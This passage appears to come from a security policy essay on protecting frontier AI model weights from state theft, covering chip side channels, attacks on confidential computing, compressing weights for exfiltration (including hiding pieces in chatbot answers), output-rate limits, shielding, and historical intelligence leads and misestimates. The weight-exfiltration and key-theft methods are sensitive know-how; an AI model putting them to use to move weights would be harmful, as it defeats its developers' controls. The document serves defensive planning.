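A frontier cluster contains tens of thousands of chips or more, and a large model's weights are spread over many of them. An eavesdropper targeting one chip also picks up noise from the others. If signals from 10,000 similar chips reach a distant antenna at equal strength, each chip supplies a ten-thousandth of the total power. The chips also sit in metal racks, which can weaken their signals. Because the chips process requests from many users together, the eavesdropper is unlikely to know the inputs.

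The power-use demonstration that the Harrises saw on a small model doesn't close this gap. They don't say what the hardware was or how the hackers took their measurements, and Batina and her colleagues had published an attack that recovered both structure and weights six years before the Harrises' report. The Harrises may know of better attacks, but as public evidence the demonstration adds nothing to what academics had already published.

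Published experiments make it very unlikely that someone outside the fence could copy a frontier model's weights from accidental signals. They provide much less evidence about a sensor inside a rack. The Harrises limit their claim to "certain conditions", and if those include equipment that a technician has planted or a supplier has altered, the claim is consistent with the public record. If they mean an antenna in a van outside the fence, the attack would have to improve on published results by many orders of magnitude.

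### Keys and topics leak more easily

Some of the most worrying recent results are about cryptographic keys. Confidential computing encrypts memory and decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's operator can't read it. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting model weights, although it wasn't yet ready for production.

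In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this technology. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they read the traffic between the processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from the protected parts of current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that a machine uses to prove it is genuine. With such a key, an unprotected machine can pass as a protected one. They showed that this also undermines the proof that Nvidia's protected GPUs offer. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke similar protections on servers with an older type of memory.

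None of these attacks copied a large model through a side channel. But if a laboratory sends its weights to any machine that can prove it is genuine, a thief with a stolen key can pass that check and receive the weights at full network speed. The thief needs physical access to a server, which guards and searches can prevent. Intel and AMD don't claim to stop attackers who have such access, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They add that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the protected part of the server's main processor, which TEE.fail attacked.

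Network traffic leaks a different kind of secret, the topic a user is asking about. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In Whisper Leak, which Microsoft published in November 2025, researchers trained software to tell from these patterns whether a user was asking about a chosen sensitive topic, in this case money laundering. They tested 28 language models, and for many of them the software scored above 98 percent on a standard measure of how well it separated such questions from ordinary ones. Several companies responded by adding random padding to their answers.

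Whisper Leak works from anywhere along the network route, which could be thousands of kilometres from the chips. But it reveals only the topic of a conversation, not its words or anything about the weights. An air-gapped project has no public traffic to watch, although links between its sites could show when it is busy. Radio signals can reveal activity too. Horvath and colleagues could see how many pieces of text the model had generated and tell large batches of work from small ones. An intelligence service that wants to know whether a rival has started using a new model heavily might find that useful, even without the weights.

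### How compression changes the arithmetic

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves could make the file much smaller than the terabyte assumed in the bandwidth argument. Companies already compress models, but only so far, because a compressed model must still run quickly. A thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly, so they can shrink the weights until the model works badly, get the small file out, and repair the damage later with some extra training on their own computers.

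Brown and colleagues claim that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible with little loss. This is what it would do to the theft of one terabyte:

| Rate | Full size | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | about 2,500 years | about 160 years | about 25 years |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | about 6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |

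Compression makes little practical difference at the slowest rate, because leaking the model would still take 25 years. At a megabit a second it matters a great deal, because a security team would probably notice a leak within three months but could easily miss one that lasted less than a day.

The evidence is much better for the lower figure than for the higher one. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times rather than 16. After repair training on about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training, its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model nearly five times larger did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers also suggest that a model with 70 billion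 weights could shrink 160 times, but for that model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked.

The reduction also depends on how many bits each weight takes up to begin with. Many companies already store each weight in eight bits, or even four. If the terabyte consists of eight-bit weights, compressing them to 1.15 bits each shrinks it only by a factor of about seven.

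Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken into the server and can run software to compress the unencrypted weights. An eavesdropper outside the server can't compress anything and receives whatever the chip emits while it works, at full size. The two threats combine only if malicious software inside the machine compresses the weights and then transmits them by radio or sound.

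An eavesdropper might still benefit from the finding that a rough copy is good enough, because if one or two bits of information about each weight suffice, the measurements needn't be very precise. But compression software is designed to limit the harm its errors do, whereas measurement noise is random. The experiments with compressed models therefore don't establish that a thief could repair a copy with random errors of the same size.

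Compressing a model can make it much faster to steal over a network. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who hides pieces of a GPT-4-sized model in the answers that a chatbot sends to 200,000 fake customers. They assume that the attacker can use a tenth of the output and that the company has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the attack each day. Their figures imply that stealing the uncompressed model through text alone would take about 6,000 days, with a 0.2 percent chance of finishing undetected. If the attacker compresses the model 32 times, the theft takes about 190 days and the chance rises to 83 percent. If every customer also receives one image a day, the theft takes less than four days.

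These results are sensitive to the assumed chance of detection, which is held constant however much data the attacker moves. An isolated project with no customers wouldn't face this attack, but the comparison matters for any defence that relies on the size of the weights.

### A physical limit on outgoing data

One such defence is a device that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits from SL4 upwards, since an attacker who controls the software could switch off a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues want such a device at the boundary of every Weight Enclave, so that an attacker couldn't remove the weights over the network even if every other measure failed.

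The limit would apply even if somebody accidentally connected an isolated network to the outside, which happens more often than the term "air gap" suggests. One expert told RAND that automated tests of classified networks detected unintended communication about 300 times a year.

The right limit on an enclave's output rate depends on how much a thief can compress the weights. For the theft of one terabyte to take at least a year, the enclave may send out no more than about 250,000 bits a second. If a thief can compress the weights by a factor of 100, the limit falls to about 2,500 bits a second. Uncompressed English text takes up roughly 48 bits a word, so the lower limit allows about 53 words a second, enough for 13 people reading at four words a second. The higher limit would serve about 1,300 readers.

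Those numbers help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Each view could be right for a different laboratory. A small group of researchers who read a model's answers could work under a tight limit, but thousands of AI agents exchanging code and data with other systems could not.

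Training across several sites is the hardest case. Machines that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, and these corrections are about as large as the weights themselves. Since each enclave must fit within a single site, Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They admit this may make training across sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention training separately at each site and exchanging corrections by drive once a day. A project that wants the limit must therefore decide early whether one site can supply enough electricity and chips.

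The limit applies only to data that passes through it, so it doesn't stop a radio signal or a drive in someone's pocket. It also lets keys and research ideas through almost immediately. Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark could help a laboratory trace a theft, but only after the thief has the model. The researchers didn't test whether a determined thief could remove it.

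### Which protections must come first

Metal shielding is the most direct defense against an eavesdropper outside. Horvath and colleagues say it would stop the leak they measured at a distance, but not one a probe picks up right beside the chip. A good shielded enclosure weakens radio waves by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Suppose that without the enclosure, the signal reaching an antenna would be as strong as the noise across a bandwidth of one billion hertz. Shannon's limit would then be one gigabit a second, enough to leak a terabyte in 2.2 hours. With the enclosure, the limit would be about 0.14 bits a second, and the terabyte would take 1.8 million years.

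At that rate, a 256-bit key would still leak in half an hour. The example deliberately favors the attacker, but it shows why a project shouldn't rely on shielding alone to protect its keys. A side-channel attack on a key normally needs many recordings of the key in use, so engineers can defend against it by changing keys often and doing the sensitive calculations in a separate, hardened device. At SL5, RAND also rules out backup ways of recovering a key, since a thief could use them too.

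Real enclosures have doors, cooling pipes and cables, and any of these can let signals out. The standard defences the Harrises list include a minimum distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment, controlled zones around the site, and optical fibre in place of copper. Fibre carries data as light, so it doesn't radiate the data as radio waves. But former government hackers told the Harrises that even private fibre links between data centres are highly vulnerable to states, so the traffic still needs encryption.

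Engineers can also make the signals less useful. For SL5, RAND suggests adding noise and random delays, and having a model take the same time over every answer, which removes the clues in its timing. An attacker can average out random noise with more recordings, so noise slows the attacker but doesn't stop the leak. Horvath and colleagues recommend techniques from cryptography against probes near the chip, such as mixing the secret values with random numbers during the calculation and changing the order of the steps. Both reduce the connection between the weights and the power use, but they may slow the chip, and even a modest slowdown is expensive on a cluster that costs billions of dollars.

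A project can add software delays, rules for keys and searches for sensors after the building opens. It can also limit outgoing data later, unless it designed its training around fast links to other sites. Distance from the fence, the weight and position of shielded rooms, and the routes of pipes and power lines are much harder to change.

Protections built into chips are the hardest to add later. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, encrypting the links between chips, and adding tamper protection to the parts where data must be readable. These features would defeat someone who taps a cable or memory module, even if they had secret methods for reading it. But a laboratory has to request them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip's basic design. A project that waits for firm proof that states can read weights from a chip's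 emissions will have to use whatever chips are already on the market.

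## What opened files show about secret capabilities and official estimates

Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how far their methods for reading chips are ahead of published experiments. But governments have opened many files on older secret methods, so historians can measure how long earlier leads lasted. They can also compare old official estimates of an adversary with what the adversary turned out to have.

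People who want to leave the threat estimate to intelligence agencies usually assume that secret methods are far more advanced than public ones and that agencies judge their adversaries well. These assumptions need separate tests, because an agency may know a technique decades before any university does and still not know whether a rival knows it too.

### Codebreakers' head starts

In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. The NSA had reviewed the design, and IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen the cipher's eight core tables of numbers. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

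In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the results that occur more often than they would by chance. The attacker gradually works out the key from these patterns. The attack worked very well against some other ciphers of the time but surprisingly badly against DES.

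Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. IBM and the NSA were therefore 16 years ahead of the public. The NSA had used its lead to strengthen the cipher, though critics accused it of weakening it.

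The lead doesn't seem to have extended to every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which works better against DES than Biham and Shamir's attack. The tables in DES offer no special protection against it, so IBM and the NSA probably didn't know of it in the 1970s, although the NSA could have known and said nothing.

Outsiders also found the cipher's main weakness, its short key, without secret knowledge. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a $20 million machine could try every possible key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Anyone could calculate the cost of trying every key, and the same is true of the limits on how much data a side channel can carry.

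Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had a shorter lead in public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ was six years ahead on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's.

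GCHQ didn't reveal any of this until December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's discovery. An outsider who learns of a secret method decades late can easily overestimate the agency's lead, because academics may have found the same method soon after the agency did. An agency may also know a method before it can use it. GCHQ made little use of its discovery at first, partly because the calculations were too demanding for the computers of the time.

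### Forty-two years of leaking signals

The longest lead in these cases involves the threat that TEMPEST protections address. *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an internal NSA article from 1972 that the agency released in 2007, traces its start to 1943, when a Bell Labs researcher noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped each time a military cipher machine took a step. He could read the secret message from the jumps.

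The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building about 80 feet from the Corps' code room in New York and recorded signals for an hour. Within a few hours they had recovered about three quarters of the text the code room had been processing.

The first detailed public demonstration came in 1985, when Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company, showed that he could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from several hundred metres away with an antenna and a slightly modified television set. Bell Labs had made its discovery 42 years earlier, on a different kind of machine, and a few public writings on computer security had already mentioned the danger in general terms.

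Bell's proposed fix required sealing the machines, which made them awkward to repair, so the Army mostly told commanders to control the area around their code rooms. Officials largely forgot the problem after the war, and the American lead lapsed until the CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951 on the same type of machine. A secret that few people know can be forgotten when they change jobs, so an agency's old discoveries don't always inform its current advice.

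Van Eck's result is also a reason for caution about the reassuring experiments on AI chips. In 1984, many computer security specialists would have dismissed the idea of reading a screen from the street. No published experiment had shown it was possible, but few people outside government had tried. Academic groups now attack AI chips every year and publish what they find, so a gap of 42 years is much less likely. If the gap were as long as IBM's 16 years, a planner in 2026 would have to guess what researchers will publish in 2042.

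### The typewriters in Moscow

Sharon Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), the NSA's history of Project GUNMAN, describes an adversary's capability. In 1983 a friendly government warned the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in a teleprinter at its own embassy. Walter Deeley, who ran the NSA's work on protecting American communications, feared that the Soviet Union had bugged American machines too. He proposed replacing the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and bringing the old machines home for examination. President Ronald Reagan approved the plan in February 1984.

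The NSA replaced about 11 tons of equipment, including cipher machines, printers, computers, copiers and typewriters. It kept the purpose secret from most of the embassy's staff and guarded the new machines against tampering in transit. At its headquarters in Maryland, about 25 people, many of them working in trailers in a car park, took the old equipment apart and X-rayed it. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug.

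The searchers found nothing for weeks. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric, a common electric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw electronics inside a metal bar that should have been solid. The searchers eventually found implants in 16 typewriters from the Moscow embassy and the consulate in Leningrad.

The Selectric prints with a ball, which a set of metal arms turns and tilts to bring the right letter forward. Soviet engineers attached magnets to these arms and hid sensors in the bar beneath them. The implant detected the arms' movements from changes in the magnetic field and stored a four-bit code for each character. After eight characters, it sent the codes in a short radio burst to a listening post.

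The code was ambiguous, and the implant missed spaces, hyphens and anything else that didn't move the ball. The listeners had to fill the gaps by working out the most likely letters, and NSA analysts showed that this was feasible.

The implants were also hard to detect. They transmitted on frequencies close to those of Soviet television stations, whose much stronger signals hid the bursts. The listeners could switch them off remotely when inspectors came, so detectors that only worked on powered electronics would miss them. NSA analysts identified five versions, some running on batteries and others on the typewriter's power supply. Soviet agents had probably reached the machines while customs officers held them in transit.

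The earliest implants dated from 1976, so some may have worked for eight years. They could capture a document before anyone encrypted it, which made the strength of the embassy's codes irrelevant.

American inspectors had expected to find microphones. Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director at the time of the search, later admitted that Americans had tended to look down on Soviet technology and had then repeatedly been surprised by it. The Americans did have some warning. In 1978, inspectors found a strange antenna in an embassy chimney but never established what it was for. The Soviet Union also told its own officials to use manual typewriters for secret documents, which would make sense if it knew that electric ones could reveal what was typed.

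GUNMAN supports the Harrises' warning about tampering in transit better than anything in their own public text. A state turned standard office equipment into transmitters, and skilled inspectors missed it for years. But the implants had to transmit very little data. A typist entering five characters a second produces about 20 bits a second in the implant's code. At that rate, one terabyte of model weights would take about 12,700 years to leak, though passwords and research plans would leak quickly.

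The case gives mixed support for trusting the agencies to judge the threat. Deeley's group took an ally's tip seriously, had the authority to empty an embassy and had the patience to examine everything, which no university could have done. But before the tip, the same government had underestimated its main adversary for years, in a building it knew was a target.

### The missile gap

The American agencies had made the opposite mistake with Soviet missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. Many Americans feared it would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their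 forecast to 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

In June 1961 the main estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force argued for more, while the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few. In September, after studying photographs from the secret Corona satellites, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25. Historians now generally put the operational force at about four launchers, which would make the February 1960 forecast 35 to 50 times too high.

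The people with the best access to secrets made this serious error, but outsiders did no better on the whole. Newspaper columnists and senators warned of even larger Soviet forces, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The agencies corrected the mistake themselves, using a classified instrument that nobody outside government had.

A planner can't count on a similar correction for side channels. A satellite can photograph launchers in the open, but an intelligence service's methods for reading chips could fit in a laboratory, and no photograph would reveal how well they work. The missile gap shows how badly agencies can guess before they have good evidence, and they probably lack good evidence about many hidden technical methods.

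### Team B and the missing sonar

During the 1960s, official forecasts of the Soviet missile force were often too low. Critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret data as his own analysts. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The government declassified the panel's report in 1992.

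Navies mostly find submarines by sound, but the Soviet Union had spent heavily on other methods, such as detecting the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water. Team B wrote that it knew of no deployed Soviet system that used these methods. It found this hard to understand given the Soviet effort, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such systems without American intelligence noticing.

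The amount of money spent was a legitimate reason to suspect a hidden system, although the money could just as well have gone into research that failed. The lack of any visible system could not make a hidden one more likely. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden system exists, and a 30 percent chance that they would notice it if it did. If they look and find nothing, the probability that it exists should fall to about 15 percent. If they had no chance of noticing it, the probability should stay at 20 percent.

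Soviet submarines did carry some sensors for detecting wakes, so Team B wasn't wholly wrong about the technology. No evidence that has emerged since suggests that these sensors could reliably find American missile submarines. The team also expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, a former official at the US arms control agency, put the actual number at 235 in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993).

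Anyone who estimates side-channel threats could make the same mistake by treating the absence of any known side-channel theft as a reason to take the threat more seriously. A rival's large budget for signals research is such a reason. Team B's outside experts made this mistake even though they had access to secret files, and the CIA's regular analysts were more accurate on several points.

### The spies at Los Alamos

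The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a government-backed superintelligence project. It had guarded sites, mail censorship and a large security force that watched people with communist ties especially closely. Army agents followed Los Alamos laboratory's scientific director Robert Oppenheimer, opened his letters and listened to his phone calls. They also uncovered Soviet attempts to recruit physicists at Berkeley.

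Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet officials himself at 19. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, worked at plants that produced materials for the bomb.

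They all had legitimate access and either memorised what they knew or wrote it down, so none of them needed an exotic method. The project's security officers were right that the Soviet Union was trying to get in, but they watched the wrong people. In RAND's terms, they understood the attacker's goals and methods fairly well but had a poor idea of its access.

American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 by reading old Soviet telegrams in a secret programme called Venona. He confessed in January 1950, but the Soviet Union had already tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

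The official forecasts had missed this too. In July 1949 American intelligence judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. A CIA memorandum repeated both dates on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists who had worked on the wartime project, had made a more accurate forecast in a 1946 book for the general public. They considered the science and industry needed to build a bomb and concluded that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five years. They presumably drew on what they had learned inside the project, but readers could follow the argument without a security clearance.

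### Comparing the cases

| Case | What insiders knew or estimated | What the public or later evidence established | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA knew it by 1974 | Biham and Shamir published it in 1990 | 16-year lead |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ had the idea in 1970 | Diffie and Hellman published it in 1976 | 6-year lead |
| Compromising signals | Bell Labs noticed them in 1943 | Van Eck demonstrated them in 1985 | 42-year lead |
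| Project GUNMAN | US inspectors expected microphones | Soviet implants had been in typewriters since 1976 | Up to 8 years undetected |
| Missile gap | 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 | About four | 35 to 50 times too high |
| Team B | 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 | About twice too high |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | About 4 years too late |

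Intelligence agencies have had real leads over public researchers in methods, and some were long. The leads were also uneven. Agencies that were 16 years ahead on one attack against DES probably hadn't found another. The size of a lead seems to depend heavily on how many people are working on the subject in public. Few academics studied cryptography before the mid-1970s, and almost none studied signals leaking from equipment before 1985. Once public researchers began working on public-key cryptography, they matched GCHQ within a few years.

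Official judgements of adversaries were much less accurate. They were too high for missiles and bombers, and too low for the atomic bomb and the typewriter implants, so a planner can't correct an agency's estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction. The errors also suggest that being ahead in a technique doesn't help much in judging others. Because the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, it knew what was possible, but it couldn't infer from that whether Soviet codebreakers had found the technique too.

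An agency that has itself tried to read AI chips through side channels can tell a project roughly what a capable state could do, and outsiders can't easily match that. Its record gives less reason for confidence in its estimates of what China can actually do.

### Which files governments open

These cases aren't a fair sample. Governments and companies usually reveal a secret method after outsiders have found it or after it has stopped being useful. Coppersmith wrote four years after Biham and Shamir published, and GCHQ disclosed its work two decades after its methods became public knowledge. If an agency discovered something in 1975 that nobody outside has matched, that discovery won't appear in any table of measured leads.

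This makes the average known lead shorter than the true average. As an invented example, suppose equal numbers of secret discoveries stay ahead for 5, 15 and 60 years. Someone who looks back after 50 years sees only the first two groups and calculates an average lead of 10 years, when the true average is nearly 27.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, making agencies look further ahead than they were. When academics discover something that no agency had thought of, nobody writes a history of the agency's failure to think of it. Stories about secret genius are also more popular than stories about universities making a discovery first. A complete list of methods would include many on which the agencies had no lead.

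The record of official estimates is also skewed, because failures lead to inquiries, memoirs and demands for declassification, while a correct estimate of a Soviet radar attracts little interest. The agencies' usual performance is probably better than these famous mistakes suggest. But some mistakes must still be secret, including ones the agencies haven't noticed.

Codebreaking is among the most secret subjects. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Venona is a partial exception, because codebreakers did most of that work after the war, though the telegrams were from the 1940s. Soghoian notes that even the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained very little about codebreaking. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, but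 outsiders know almost nothing about which codes they have broken.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA warned in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Private companies had thus found something important in the NSA's own speciality. The agencies did not name the companies or the cryptography. After consulting the companies, they assessed that recent advances do not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

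The stronger wording comes from a separate NSA release of the same day, quoted at length in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). The agency wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, present a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

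The two texts are compatible. Valsorda points out that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if an attack already works but few organisations can afford it. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, makes a similar assumption in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. It hasn't been told the details, but it understands that someone has made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers. Its engineers assume that well-resourced states could now break that system for high-value targets, and a superintelligence project would be one.

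#### What outsiders worked out

Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, tried to identify the weakness from the NSA's guidance. The agency tells operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including all elliptic curves except two large ones. Computers use these mathematical objects to agree on keys and sign messages, and 256-bit curves protect much of the web's traffic. The guidance doesn't single out RSA, the older alternative, or mention any breakthrough in quantum computers. Valsorda concluded that somebody had probably found a way to break or seriously weaken 256-bit curves with ordinary computers.

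The list could be mostly a reminder of old rules, which weakens his reasoning. Matishak and Martin (2026) observe in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway. Soghoian reports some support for Valsorda from Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert. Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one common 256-bit curve was broken, in cryptographers' broad sense of the word. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

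Others urged restraint. The experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Part of the confusion came from a theoretical result about another kind of cryptography, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

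#### Whether the NSA already knew

The Journal's reporters described the weaknesses as "previously unknown". If the NSA hadn't known of them either, private firms had overtaken it in its own field, even though it employs more mathematicians than any other organization in the country. That would reverse the pattern of the 1970s, and it would mean that the companies the agencies are supposed to warn had alerted them to a major threat.

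Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that by 2015 the NSA already knew an expensive attack on smaller elliptic curves and kept quiet so that it could use it. That year the agency removed the common 256-bit curve from its approved list but kept a 384-bit one. It also advised suppliers who still used RSA not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves, although quantum computers threaten both. On Wang's theory, the NSA had a lead of at least 11 years and admitted the problem in 2026 only because other countries' AI models might soon find the same attack.

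The 2015 list has a more ordinary explanation. The earlier rules allowed weaker settings for SECRET information than for TOP SECRET, while the new list used one set of rules for both. It also dropped the smaller version of AES, which is a different kind of cipher from the curve. This doesn't explain why the NSA still allowed RSA at a strength comparable to that of the curve it removed. Wang's theory is possible, but it rests on one blogger's reading of odd choices, and Soghoian rightly says that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA knew.

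IBM's history is a reason not to assume the companies were first. Its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis independently, but according to Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001), the NSA apparently already knew of it. A company that brings a discovery to the agency may be telling it something new or something it has kept secret for years, and the public announcement could look the same either way.

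The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A superintelligence project that sends research between sites can't retrieve traffic a rival has recorded, so waiting to learn who discovered the weakness before acting would be a mistake. A builder who had followed the NSA's approved list since 2015 would already have stopped using the curves now under suspicion.

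## Why cleared and uncleared experts differ, and who could join their knowledge

Planners of a superintelligence project will hear very different threat estimates from people with security clearances and people without them. A builder can follow an approved list of ciphers without knowing the reasons behind it, but no such list covers the whole threat. Secret facts explain part of the gap between the estimates. The rest comes from skewed samples, conflicting interests and different questions that sound the same, all of which affect people with clearances too.

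### Attacks that never become public

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that people who judge advanced methods only by detected operations will underestimate how feasible and common those methods are.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service runs 50 operations against technology companies. Forty use ordinary methods, and half of those are exposed. Ten use advanced methods, and each has a 5 percent chance of being exposed.

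| Method | Operations | Chance of exposure | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Advanced | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Advanced share | 20% | | about 2% |

An outsider who counts public cases would think that about 2 percent of the operations were advanced, when the true share is 20 percent. There is also about a 60 percent chance that all ten advanced operations stay hidden, which would leave the outsider without a single example.

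Someone who knew the exposure rates could correct for this. But the rate for advanced operations is secret, and the estimate depends heavily on it. One exposed case suggests about 20 operations if 5 percent are exposed, and about 100 if only 1 percent are.

Cleared people also see a skewed sample, because an agency's specialists spend much of their time on cases that ordinary defenders couldn't handle. Suppose there are ten advanced operations and 40 ordinary ones, so 20 percent are advanced. If a specialist sees eight of the advanced operations and ten of the ordinary ones, 44 percent of the cases she knows are advanced. RAND doesn't separate foreign attacks from those the interviewees' own government carried out, so their remark may partly describe American skill at staying hidden.

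### Knowing one's own side's tools

An officer who has used a secret method knows that it works, and may assume that a rival service has it too. This assumption raises cleared experts' estimates of the threat. It is sometimes right. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA hacking tools since at least March 2016, a year before an anonymous group published the originals. Symantec thought the Chinese hackers might have rebuilt the tools after seeing them in an attack.

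Nobody knows how often two intelligence services independently discover the same flaw. In 2017 RAND's Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied a different set of flaws that year and estimated a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent. Neither figure includes flaws that another service found and kept secret.

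Inside knowledge can also lower an estimate. An agency that has spent years trying and failing to read a particular chip from across the street has evidence that the attack is hard. Failed programmes rarely leave signs that outsiders could notice, so a cleared expert who seems unworried about side channels may have a good reason that they can't disclose.

### Questions that sound alike

People often use an attack's price to judge whether it is realistic. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code on a victim's computer through the Chrome browser. That is the total cost for an attacker who starts with nothing, while a state that already has the method pays only to use it again.

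A service might spend $20 million on a portable kit for picking up signals from chips, then $100,000 each time it uses the kit. An outsider who estimates the cost of a single attack from scratch would get $20.1 million, while an officer who already has the kit would count only $100,000. The outsider will therefore tend to underestimate how often the state attacks. But the officer's figure is too low if using the kit can expose it. If each use carries a 5 percent chance of losing the $20 million kit, the expected loss is $1 million, which brings the cost per use to $1.1 million.

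Experts can also misread each other's probabilities. RAND's scores describe a single operation, whereas an intelligence officer may be thinking of a campaign lasting years. A 10 percent chance of success becomes about 65 percent over ten independent attempts. Similarly, an officer who gives an intelligence service a 90 percent chance of getting in over 20 independent attempts implies a chance of only about 11 percent per attempt. An engineer who says "10 percent" and an officer who says "90 percent" may therefore agree about how likely a method is to work each time and differ only in the number of attempts they assume.

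### What cleared people can't see

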